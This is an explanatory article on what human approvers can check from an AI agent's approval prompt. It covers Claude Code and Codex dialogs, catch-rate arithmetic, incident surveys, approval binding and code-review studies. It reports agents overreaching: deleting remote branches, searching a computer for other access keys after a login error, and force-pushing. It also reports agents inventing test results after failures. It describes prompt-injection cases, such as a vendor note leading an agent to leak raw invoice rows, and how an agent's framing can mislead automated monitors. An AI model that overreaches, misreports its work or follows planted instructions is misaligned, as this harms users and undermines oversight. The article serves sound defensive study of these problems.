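# What human approvers can verify about an agent action from a brief preview

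## What does a person see when an agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, fetching web pages or sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, and agents sometimes choose the wrong one. Many agent products therefore pause before an action and show a person an *approval prompt*, a short request to allow or refuse it. The part of the prompt that shows the action is the *preview*. It may be a one-sentence description, the command itself, the recipient of a message, or the lines of a file that would change. The person who answers is the *approver*, who is usually also the one who gave the agent its task. Some approvers are at the keyboard when the prompt appears, while others read it on a phone or in a chat window between other messages.

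*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and system cards. It found approval prompts in 15 of them. Only limits on what an agent can reach (folders, tools, networks) were more common, in 16. The 21 systems include two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose makers document the approval prompt in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish.

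### From the agent's choice to the execution

When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the model might edit a file and then decide to run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so it produces a *tool call*, structured text that names a tool (here Bash, the program that executes typed commands) and the input for it (here `npm test`). The software around the model receives the tool call and first runs any hooks, which are small programs that can block the call or pass it on. Whatever the hooks' result, the software also applies standing rules, which are permissions that somebody set in advance for a whole class of actions. It checks for a matching rule that denies the call, then for one that requires approval, then for one that allows it. The first match decides, so a broad denial overrides a narrow permission. Commands on a built-in read-only list, such as those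 that list or search files, normally run without a prompt.

If none of this determines whether the command can run, and the session is in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, the software opens a dialog and the agent waits. If the person approves, the software runs the command and returns the output to the model. If the person refuses, the command doesn't run. The person can type a reason for refusing, which the model receives before it continues; refusing without a reason ends the agent's turn. Anthropic points out that the software, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions to the model can change what it attempts, but not what the software allows.

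Codex follows much the same order. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes the messages between the agent's server and the app on the user's screen. When the agent proposes a change to a file, the server first sends the proposed lines, then requests approval. The app returns the person's decision, and the server then reports the change as completed, failed or declined.

The two products differ more in when they stop to ask. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex runs inside a sandbox, which the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's standard setting lets it edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking, but it asks before editing files outside that folder or running commands that need the network. It can also ask before making connected-app calls that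 have side effects, and it always asks if the app's maker has labelled the call destructive. A Codex approver should therefore see fewer prompts, with a larger share of them about actions that cross a boundary.

Defaults have also changed since the survey. Wang and colleagues wrote in April that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the person's place and routine prompts disappear. People still get prompts if they choose Manual mode, if auto mode is unavailable, or if one of their own rules requires one. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default and has an optional automatic reviewer.

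### In the terminal

Most of Claude Code's prompts appear in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The prompt for the test run is titled "Bash command". Below the title, it shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a notice that the command requires approval, followed by a question and four choices.

The software supplies the title, the line about approval and the question. For a shell command, the description is the model's account of what the command does, or a copy of the command if the model gave no account. The model also writes the command, but the computer executes only the command, so the description has no effect on what runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automated check receives only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the descriptions and the agent's other prose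 so that the agent cannot use them to lead the check to a bad decision. A human approver, however, sees the description above the command.

The four choices reach very different distances:

- "Yes" covers this one call.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves a standing rule. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers the test command with whatever the agent adds after it, in all future sessions in that code repository.
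- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves the command and hands later decisions in the session to the automated check. This choice does not appear on every prompt.
- "No" refuses.

For a file edit, the longer approval lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic's prompt also offers lasting approvals only when it can display everything they would allow. Otherwise, the person can approve the action only once. Even so, someone who meant to permit one test run can grant permanent permission by pressing the adjacent key.

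Codex leaves more of what the approver sees to the app's developer. In OpenAI's protocol, a request to run a command can omit the reason, the working folder and even the command. A request for network access includes the host and the protocol, and OpenAI warns app developers not to count on the command as a meaningful preview. Approving one such request may release several others waiting for the same destination. An approval request for a file change contains identifiers and, at most, a reason and a folder. The changed lines arrive in an earlier message, so the app has to combine the two for the approver.

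### On a phone and in a chat

OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT mobile app on 14 May 2026. The agent keeps running on the user's computer, and the phone shows its state. The launch post, OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), describes one user starting an investigation while waiting for coffee and another settling a design question during a commute. OpenAI's *Remote connections* lists what a user can open on the phone: diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new file), test results, terminal output and screenshots. It does not specify which of these appear next to the approve button. A careful approver can therefore look up a lot, but may have to leave the prompt to do it.

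Anthropic similarly lets users answer approval requests from a phone. The Claude app connects to a session on the user's own machine, which can stay in Manual mode. A push notification can arrive when the agent needs a decision, though Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* says that the model determines when to send one. GitHub's *About remote control* describes remote answers for the command-line version of its Copilot agent, also intended to keep tasks from waiting while their owners are away. Some clients require even fewer steps. Happier's *How to approve Claude permissions from your phone*, a guide to a third-party app, describes notifications that can include Allow and Deny buttons. Whether people read less on a small screen is a separate question, and payment and login confirmations so far provide better evidence on it than agents do.

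Previews can be shortest in chat apps. Claude Code can relay its approval prompts to Telegram, Discord or iMessage, a feature still in research preview. It passes four fields to a relay program: a five-letter code that identifies the request, the tool's name, a description, and the tool's input. The relay program's developer decides which fields the chat message shows. In its May 2026 documentation, Anthropic suggested omitting the input where there is room for only one line, and the sample program's message contained only the tool's name, the description and instructions for replying. Someone who approves a shell command from such a message has read only the agent's description of the command.

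When the relay program shows the input, the approver may not see all of it. Older versions of Claude Code cut the input off after 200 characters, so if a long command began by installing packages and ended by uploading a file, the approver would have seen only the installation. Anthropic's *Channels reference* gives the present limit as 3,500 characters per field. Claude Code shortens longer text by removing the middle and stating how many characters it removed. It also neutralises invisible characters and characters that reverse the reading direction, since either could make a command look like a different one. It masks access keys and tokens in a format it recognises, but never masks text containing path or web-address characters, so that a mask cannot hide where data is going. Secrets without a recognisable prefix, such as ordinary passwords, reach the relay program unmasked.

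The approver replies in chat with yes or no and the five-letter code. The answer applies only to that call, and there is no "always" option. The terminal dialog stays open in the meantime, and the software applies whichever answer comes first. A chat approval therefore commits the approver to less than a careless choice in the terminal can, but the preview may also show much less.

### How common each kind of preview is

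Wang and colleagues sort agent systems' previews by how much information they give the approver. The paper includes examples of each kind but no counts.

The least informative approval prompts ask "Allow this action?" with no context, as in ChatGPT's Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus. The next level shows the raw text of the command, which is Claude Code's default. Some systems also explain the risk, including Google's Gemini CLI when it requests wider permissions. Claude Code shows a diff for file edits, and the coding agent Devin presents a plan before it starts and a diff of its finished work. The richest of these forms, used in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, shows a summary that the approver can expand.

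Wang and colleagues' main observation is that the informative previews, diffs and plans, accompany file edits and whole plans. Most prompts in production, they write, concern single commands and show the raw command on one line, which they call the case where information is shallowest. That is slightly overstated, since "Allow this action?", which is also on their list, contains less. A raw command is at least exact, and they grant that technical users can judge one. But it doesn't show what the named files contain, who else uses them, or why the agent chose this step, all of which the approver would need to know to judge its consequences. Their claim about "most prompts" is based on how the products work by default, not on a count of prompts that people received.

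### Where harmful requests come from

A request counts as harmful if a user who fully understood what the action does would refuse it. Anthropic's post on auto mode distinguishes the causes of harmful requests, with cases from an internal incident log. Three of these causes matter most for an approver.

The first is honest error, where the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) for its own. The second is *overreach*, where the agent does more than the user asked. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command that deleted branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access keys without asking. Anthropic finds overreach tricky to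 catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. In practice, the two can overlap. When a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest-matching name, it was both guessing and exceeding its instructions.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and reading it redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. For example, the text might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a certain address "for validation". Anthropic adds a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own. The approver would see its requests in the same dialog as all the others, and the dialog doesn't show what caused a request.

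### Counting catches and mistakes

Four measures describe how well approvers do. The *base rate* is the share of all requests that are harmful. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful requests that approvers refuse, and the harmful requests they allow are *misses*. The *false refusal rate* is the share of legitimate requests that approvers refuse. False refusals cost something too, since the agent stops or has to find another way to do work that was fine. Take an invented approver who answers 100 requests, 5 of them harmful:

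| | Harmful | Legitimate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3 (catches) | 4 (false refusals) | 7 |
| Allowed | 2 (misses) | 91 | 93 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The base rate is 5%, the catch rate is 60% (3 in 5), and the false refusal rate is about 4% (4 in 95). The approval rate, the share of all requests that the person allows, is 93%.

That last figure matches a real one. Anthropic reports in the same post that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and mentions it in a passage on approval fatigue. The fatigue may well be real, but the number does not establish it. Keep the 93 approvals and move the seven refusals around. If all five harmful requests are among the seven, the catch rate is 100%. If none of them is, it is zero. Both approvers have an approval rate of 93%. In symbols, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false refusal rate *f*:

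approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

We can't work out three unknowns from the approval rate alone. When harmful requests are rare, the first product is tiny whatever *c* is, so the approval rate mostly reflects how often people turn down legitimate requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect approver allows 99.9% of requests and someone who always presses yes allows 100%.

A high approval rate proves that the approver missed harmful requests only if the base rate of harmful requests exceeds the refusal rate. If 20 of 100 requests were harmful and the approver refused only 7, at least 13 harmful ones got through. In ordinary use, the base rate is probably well below the refusal rate. Anthropic could gather only 52 real cases of overreach to test its automated check, and said the number was small because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session. It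 did not report the total number of sessions, so the rate cannot be calculated. The base rate also depends on which requests reach a person. In auto mode, the software asks the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Harmful requests are presumably more common at that point than among the dozens of prompts in a routine Manual mode session. Measuring the share of harmful requests that approvers catch requires independent knowledge of which requests were harmful, which an agent product's logs do not record.

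## What could even a perfect reader verify from the preview?

An approver who sees only the preview cannot tell a harmful request from a legitimate one when both produce the same preview, even with unlimited time and a full understanding of every character. Refusing 30% of such previews stops, on average, 30% of the harmful requests behind them and 30% of the legitimate ones, so the catch rate for these requests equals the false refusal rate.

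The same reasoning gives an upper limit for all requests together. Let *v* be the share of harmful requests whose harm is visible in the preview, and *p* the share of harmless-looking previews that the reader refuses anyway. The catch rate cannot exceed

*v* + (1 − *v*)*p*

If *v* is 60%, a reader who never refuses a harmless-looking request catches at most 60% of harmful requests. To catch 80%, the reader would also have to refuse half of the requests that look harmless. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all of those refusals would block legitimate work. The value of *v* depends on the agent's task and on which facts the preview includes.

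### Where the facts are

| Where the approver could find the fact | Examples |
|---|---|
| In the preview | The recipient of a message, the amount of a payment, the path of a file, the verb (read, send, delete) |
| One more look away | The contents of an attachment, the code in a script, the files that a pattern matches |
| In no preview | Later effects, changes in the outside world, why the agent chose the action |

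A preview can contain enough information for an approver to catch a wrong action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which a user asked GitHub's Copilot to move a file and the agent proposed deleting the whole folder. The permission prompt stopped the deletion. To catch the error, the approver only had to compare the proposed action with the request.

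Some facts are clear from a preview only to people who know the command. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. An approver would need to know about the bypass already, since it isn't stated in the command's text.

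The same paper describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a user's desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. Listing the files in the preview would have let the user see that the photos were among them, so the designer of a prompt has some control over *v*.

Even a perfect reader can need several files to work out what one command will do. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examines files that people approve before software goes live. Such a file might contain only `terraform apply`, a command that creates cloud resources, while the permissions it grants are in other files that the command loads. In 20 cases from public code repositories, between 2 and 44 files determined the outcome, with a median of 5. Hossen chose the cases because one file led to others, so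 the median does not describe commands in general. Tracing the files was hard even as a research task. Of 30 candidate lists that Hossen audited reference by reference, 12 needed correction and 7 could not be completed.

An approver can't verify other facts from the preview, however long they look. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that asks to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Between the approval and the update, the company might block the vendor. A trigger, which is a rule inside the database that reacts to changes, might add a notification that nobody approved. If the agent sends a payment request to a remote service and the reply gets lost, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and a second attempt may pay twice. A database administrator could have found the trigger beforehand, but nobody could have seen the later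 block or the lost reply, because neither had happened yet.

The agent's reasons are also hard to establish. Suppose it asks to cancel job abc123, an ID the user never mentioned. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated check can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up, because the check receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the tools' output. A human approver could search the session for the query to see where the ID came from, but would still have to infer why the agent picked that job over another. Asking the agent wouldn't settle this, because its answer would only be more text from the same model.

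### A routine command: `python3 setup.py`

Many Python projects include a script called `setup.py`, which prepares the software for use. An agent working on such a project asks to run `python3 setup.py`.

1. The approver reads the preview and can verify two things: the program that will run is Python, and the file it will run has an ordinary name.
2. If the approver agrees, Python opens the file and carries out whatever instructions it contains, usually with the user's own access to the computer. None of those instructions were in the preview.
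3. The approver could open the script first. In the security demonstration that Zhong and colleagues cite for this command, the script sent system files to an attacker's server, which a competent reader might well have spotted.
4. The script may in turn load other files or install packages, and the approver would have to read those too. If it downloads code while running, that code may not be on the computer yet.

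Zhong and colleagues give a similar example with `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program. One of the packages the project depends on contains a malicious build script, which reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and changes the command line's settings. The approver sees a request to build the project, which is exactly what the agent intends to do. Neither the agent nor the approver knows about the script.

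Anthropic's automated check addresses part of this problem. If the agent writes a file and then runs it, the check is instructed to judge the file's contents as well as the command that runs it. Human approvers can follow the same rule, but the prompt to run the file doesn't repeat what they saw when the agent asked to write it.

### What 290 incident reports contain

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of 13 agent products misusing files. Most (205) came from GitHub issue pages, where users report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as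 weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

To find the causes, the researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and they reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes.

User review played a part in 105 reports. Of these, 80 were labeled as automatic approval, which includes users who had switched on "YOLO mode", a setting that lets every action run without a prompt. Another label, uninformative prompt, applied to 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Six reports carry both labels. In the 74 where automatic approval was the only problem with user review, a better preview would not have helped, because the users had stopped looking at previews.

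Some of the uninformative prompts were long. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for the old and new words. The script changed one line. A before-and-after view could have shown that change in a few words and would have been easier to read than the command.

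The 31 reports show that uninformative prompts occur in real products and contribute to harm, but not how common such prompts are. People write reports when something has gone wrong, so they will rarely report cases like the folder that Copilot didn't get to delete. Nobody counted the approvals that went well, so neither 31 out of 290 nor 31 out of 105 is a miss rate.

### A permitted recipient: `report.csv`

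Looking inside a file is sometimes not enough either, because what makes the action harmful may be an earlier step. The main example in Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, goes as follows:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send an external auditor "summary totals only".
2. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection.
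3. Following the planted text, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
4. The agent asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The approver checks the last request and correctly finds that the agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file still breaks the user's rule.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative violation*. An approver can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier events, or with the material the agent used to make a file. In a *local violation*, the approver can see the harm in the request itself. If the agent had asked to send the same file to a prohibited address, the address alone would have been reason to refuse. Displaying the recipient in large type would help an approver notice the prohibited address, but not the raw rows.

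In this case, opening the attachment would probably have been enough, since raw invoice rows don't look like totals. It would not have been enough if the user had forbidden the agent to use one supplier's figures at all and the agent had included them in a total. The file would then contain a single number, and nothing in it would show where that number came from.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what each tool call actually did and tracks where the data came from. When the agent writes a file from several inputs, the monitor assigns the file the origins of all of them, even if some inputs didn't end up in the text. `report.csv` therefore stays linked to the raw rows. Before a consequential action, the monitor checks these origins against the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record has gaps, "unknown".

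In a test on 80 scripted cumulative violations (five variants of each of 16 scenarios), this monitor detected 69. It detected 16 without its running record of earlier steps, and 30 with the record but without the comparison to the user's restriction. Software does not have lapses of attention, so these losses come from missing information. A human approver who sees only the pending action lacks the history and, unless they remember it, the restriction.

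This can happen without an attacker. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records during a data analysis and so changes the population that the result describes. The choice may be reasonable, but the user should get to judge it. The evidence of such choices is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. A later request for approval to send the finished analysis to a colleague would contain none of that evidence.

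An action's risk also depends on what else the agent's session includes, such as other tools. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, point out that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It becomes risky when the same session also includes text from strangers and a way to send data out, and a preview of the email search shows neither.

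### The agent's description and the recorded arguments

Besides the agent's description, a preview may show the tool call's *arguments*, which are the values the software will pass to the tool, such as the recipient, path or amount. If the software displays these arguments faithfully, the message will go to the address on the screen. The description does not determine the outcome in this way.

An agent's description of an action tends to be wrong in the same cases as the action itself. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy will ask to delete it and describe it as a test copy. The approver then sees a request and a description that agree because both rest on the same mistake.

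The incident reports contain many poor accounts by agents, though the agents gave them after acting, not before. Among the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted, in 68% it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it made false statements about what had happened, such as invented test results. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose automated check did worse on cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and the tools' output. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and left more room for the agent's framing to influence the result.

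Labels supplied by a tool's maker have a similar weakness. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can be labelled "read-only" or "destructive", but its maker can label it read-only even if it deletes files. The protocol's specification therefore requires apps to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. It also recommends that apps show users a tool's inputs before calling it.

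Attackers can also make previews misleading. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the confirmation from the pending action itself. The paper's browser agent reads the destination, recipient, amount and file from the form it is about to submit, and shows them in a part of the window that the web page can't alter.

Descriptions are still useful because most people can't interpret a long command unaided, and a description gives them a claim to compare with the arguments. If the description mentions a test run but the command contains an upload, the mismatch is itself a reason to refuse.

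### Making the approval apply to what runs

An approver's check is of little use if a different action then runs. The software therefore has to bind the approval to the action by storing exactly what the person approved and comparing it with what is about to happen. Irshad and colleagues repeat the comparison at the moment of execution. They trace the idea to digital signatures, where it is called "what you see is what you sign". In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), software rather than the agent writes the confirmation, and each confirmation covers one execution of one action. Any change to the action or its consequences requires a new approval.

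Zhang and colleagues also tie the approval to the state of the task. If the company blocks the vendor of invoice 4711 after the approval, the approval lapses. A retry also can't reuse the approval, which prevents the second payment.

Even identical arguments can have different effects. If someone approves `python3 setup.py` and the agent later edits the script, the same command can then do something else. Hossen measured how often this kind of change happens in ordinary software development, with no attacker involved. In the history of the 20 repositories, 542 saved changes affected at least one file that the approved run would read. In 296 of them (55%), the file that a person would have approved stayed the same and the change was in another file the run would read. With only 20 repositories, the percentage is imprecise (95% interval 36% to 71%).

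A stricter approval would store a digital fingerprint covering every file the run reads, and would lapse if any of them changed. In Hossen's data, about one saved change in ten would have caused such an approval to lapse. Standing rules in Claude Code and Codex, the two agent products Hossen examined, match only the text of a command, so permission to run `npm test` continues to apply however much the tests change.

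Someone still has to list the files. When Hossen asked the two agents to list them, the lists were complete in 59 of 62 attempts. In two of the three failures, the approval was for a Terraform deployment but listed no Terraform file, and nothing about those records distinguished them from the complete ones. Hossen concludes that software should compute the fingerprint and take the file list from a source it can check, treating the agent's list only as a proposal.

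### What only the approver knows

The approver has better evidence than any software about what they meant. The user who said "clean up old branches" knows whether that included the branches on the remote server. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automated check had detected the dangerous part of the action but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it detected a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, but counted the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as consent. The user could have corrected that mistake at once.

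Anthropic also tried a version of the check that was given only the tool calls, without the user's messages. It let the fewest harmful actions through, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the user's messages, a check can estimate how dangerous an action is but can't determine whether the user wanted it.

An approver's intention helps only when the preview includes the detail it concerns. A user who meant only the local branches can refuse immediately if the prompt lists remote ones, but can't tell from "Delete 14 old branches" whether any are remote. Some users will never have thought about remote branches and have to decide what they want while the agent waits. An approver who did not set the task, such as a colleague covering for someone else, has to find the original instruction first. For that reason, Hossain and colleagues put the user's restriction, word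 for word, at the top of their approval screen.

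## How much do careful code reviewers find, and at what speed?

Readers also miss errors that are in plain view. Since the 1970s, software engineers have measured how often this happens, because many teams have people read new code before it is used. These readers work under much better conditions than someone answering an approval prompt. They have the whole program and a description of what it should do, they may have hours to read it, and they know their job is to find mistakes.

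In a *code inspection*, members of a small team prepare separately and then go through the code together at a meeting. In a *code review*, which is less formal, one or more people read a change, usually on their own screens, and comment on it. Both are meant to find *defects*, places where the program would behave incorrectly.

### The share found and the number found

Some inspection studies report the share of the code's defects that reviewers found. Others report the *defect density*, the number found per thousand lines of code. Only the share is comparable to a catch rate, and a high density may simply mean that the code had many defects. For example, a reviewer who finds 12 defects in 1,000 lines has found 80% of them if the code contained 15 and 20% if it contained 60, but the density is 12 in both cases.

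To calculate the share of defects that reviewers find, researchers need to know the total number. They can plant the defects themselves, or they can add up the ones reviewers found and the ones that turn up later in testing and use. The second method leaves out defects that nobody ever notices, so it overstates the share that reviewers found.

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many defects a piece of code contains. If one reviewer finds 10 defects, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, then the first reviewer seems to find about half of the defects, and the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, considered this method for inspections at the telephone equipment maker Lucent and rejected it, partly because reviewers often found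 completely different defects. The formula divides by zero when there is no overlap. Two fairly good reviewers could easily have no finds in common, because each inspection found so few defects. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, and at the median density of 12 defects per thousand lines, an inspection would find three or four. The lack of overlap therefore doesn't show that each reviewer missed nearly everything.

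### Half to four fifths of the known defects

The best-known high figure comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that many later studies use as their reference. It considers four people a good team size. A trained moderator runs the inspection, and the others take the roles of designer, coder and tester. Everyone first studies the material alone. At the meeting, one person paraphrases it piece by piece while the rest look for errors. They note each error without discussing how to fix it.

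Fagan measured the share of errors that inspections found, which he called error detection efficiency. In 1975 the insurer Aetna used the inspection procedure on a business program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing the individual modules found another 8 per thousand. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use found none, so the inspections found 38 of 46, or 82%.

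The 82% covers two rounds of inspection, one of the design and one of the code, and Fagan doesn't separate them. It also depends on the later count being complete. It corresponds to roughly 170 errors found in inspection and 35 found later. If another 50 had gone unnoticed for those six months, the share would be 66%. In a systems programming case, the two rounds together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, and Fagan notes that each round alone must have found less than that. He was arguing for his own procedure and warned that the IBM results could not represent every situation.

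Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied far more cases, in two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The programs came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers complete a series of assignments and log their time and defects at each step. When people reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower, they found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews. A later analysis of data from the same kind of course, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), reports that 53% of design defects were found in design review.

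These programmers were reviewing their own work, so they knew what each line was for. Someone reading an agent's command can't assume they know this about each part of it. But the programmers may also have missed errors because they saw what they meant to write. They reviewed their code before compiling it, so some of the defects were ones the compiler would have reported. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, a dissertation based mostly on such course data, cautions that generalising from classrooms to industry is a notable challenge.

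Even so, the two sources are reasonably consistent. People who look for defects and take their time find somewhere between half and four fifths of the defects that are ever found, though reaching the upper end took a team and two rounds.

### One reader, two or four

An approver is normally one person, and Porter and colleagues tested how much the number of reviewers matters. Their experiment ran for 18 months from June 1994 on a real project, a compiler for the programmers of Lucent's telephone switches, with more than 55,000 new lines of C++. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code one, two or four reviewers, and either one inspection team or two. They drew the reviewers at random from 11 developers, all with at least five years in the organisation. One researcher joined the project and attended 125 of the 130 meetings to check the records.

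The researchers could not determine what share of the defects the teams found, so they compared the number of defects found per thousand lines of code. The comparison is fair because random assignment spreads good and bad code across the team sizes. Single reviewers found fewer defects than teams of two or four, which did not differ significantly from each other. Two people who inspected the same code separately did about as well as two who met as a team.

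The result for single reviewers rests on only seven inspections, because the project dropped that arrangement as ineffective. It may understate the gap between single reviewers and teams. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report in a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, that the project used single reviewers only in its first phase, when the code yielded more defects per inspection than it did later. Single reviewers therefore found the fewest defects even though they had more to find than most of the teams.

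The follow-up also looked at why inspections differed so much. A statistical model based on the code's purpose, its length, and whether either of two particular developers was on the team accounted for about half of the variation in defects found. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides summarising the research programme, put the contribution of team size and the other arrangements at about 2%. Who reads and what they read matter much more than how the team organises the reading. An average catch rate for "human review" therefore hides large differences between reviewers. Paulk also found order-of-magnitude differences in performance between programmers.

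### What reviewers object to

Most of what the Lucent reviewers wrote down was not a defect in the sense used here. Porter and colleagues followed up every issue recorded at the meetings by asking the code's author what had come of it:

| Outcome of the issue | Share of issues recorded at meetings |
|---|---|
| Changed for readability or coding standards only | 60% |
| No change needed | 22% |
| True defect: broke a requirement or the design, or made the system inefficient | 18% |

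Only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted on their own before the meeting turned out to be true defects. Some reviewers raised few issues of any kind, while others raised many that were rejected at the meeting or concerned only style.

The percentages describe what people noticed, which may not match what was in the code. A reviewer can spot a clumsy variable name by reading the line it's on, but to notice that a program never handles a refund, they have to know that refunds exist and look for code that isn't there. About half of the errors found in the Aetna inspections were logic errors, and most of those were things missing from the program. But Aetna's inspectors had the specification and a procedure that took them through every branch. Fagan remarks that people have to be taught or prompted to find errors, not just told to find them.

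Looking harder also produces more false alarms. The slides describe an experiment in which 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers searched written software requirements for faults. Some searched alone and then met as a team, while others searched alone twice. Those who searched twice found the most faults, but they also raised the most issues that weren't faults. A code reviewer can raise a doubt as a comment for the author to dismiss, but an approver who acts on a mistaken doubt refuses a legitimate action.

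### Reading speed

The most widely repeated advice on review speed comes from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. It studied ten months of code reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco, where 50 developers used SmartBear's product to review every change to a conferencing system. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's summary in AgileConnection, covers 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear recommends reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

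A review speed of 400 lines an hour is 9 seconds a line, which is easier to compare with a short preview.

| Source | Lines per hour | Seconds per line for each reader | Share of known defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems code | 125 alone, 150 in the meeting | 29 + 24 | About two thirds in one case, with design inspection |
| Fagan, Aetna program | 709 alone, 539 in the meeting | 5 + 7 | 82%, with design inspection |
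| Kemerer and Paulk, own code | 200 or fewer | 18 or more | More than half |
| AgileConnection, SmartBear's advice | 300 to 500 | 7 to 12 | Unknown |

Fagan's figures for systems code are deliberately cautious ones for planning a schedule, and he doesn't report how fast the team in the two-thirds case read. The Aetna figures are measurements. At Lucent, the median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or 79 seconds per line, counting everyone's preparation and the meeting.

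Aetna's inspectors read four to five times as fast as Fagan's planning figures for systems code, yet they found a larger share of the defects, so speed alone does not decide how much reviewers find. The obvious explanation is that a business program is easier to read than part of an operating system. Code difficulty confounds all observational data on review speed, because easy code gets read fast and may also have fewer defects to find.

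SmartBear's evidence is especially exposed to this problem because it consists of defect densities, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Conley's blog post about the study quotes its result that density was below average in 87% of cases above 450 lines an hour. Such a pattern can appear even if fast reviewers miss nothing, because writing up defects takes time. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, needs three minutes to write up each defect, and never misses one. A 200-line file with ten defects takes this reviewer an hour, 30 minutes to read and 30 to write up. A 200-line file with one defect takes 33 minutes. The first review has a speed of 200 lines an hour and a density of 50, and the second has a speed of 364 lines an hour and a density of 5. The faster review has a lower density only because its file had fewer defects.

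The limit on how long a review should last has even less evidence behind it. SmartBear divides its maximum of 400 lines by its maximum speed of 400 lines an hour to get a maximum of one hour. It adds that performance generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work. Fagan had said that a team's detection starts to decline after two hours and recovers after a period of different activity. Neither SmartBear's article nor Fagan presents measurements of reviewers tiring. The developers at Cisco can't all have kept to such limits, since they covered 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 lines each, though a few very large changes could account for much of that.

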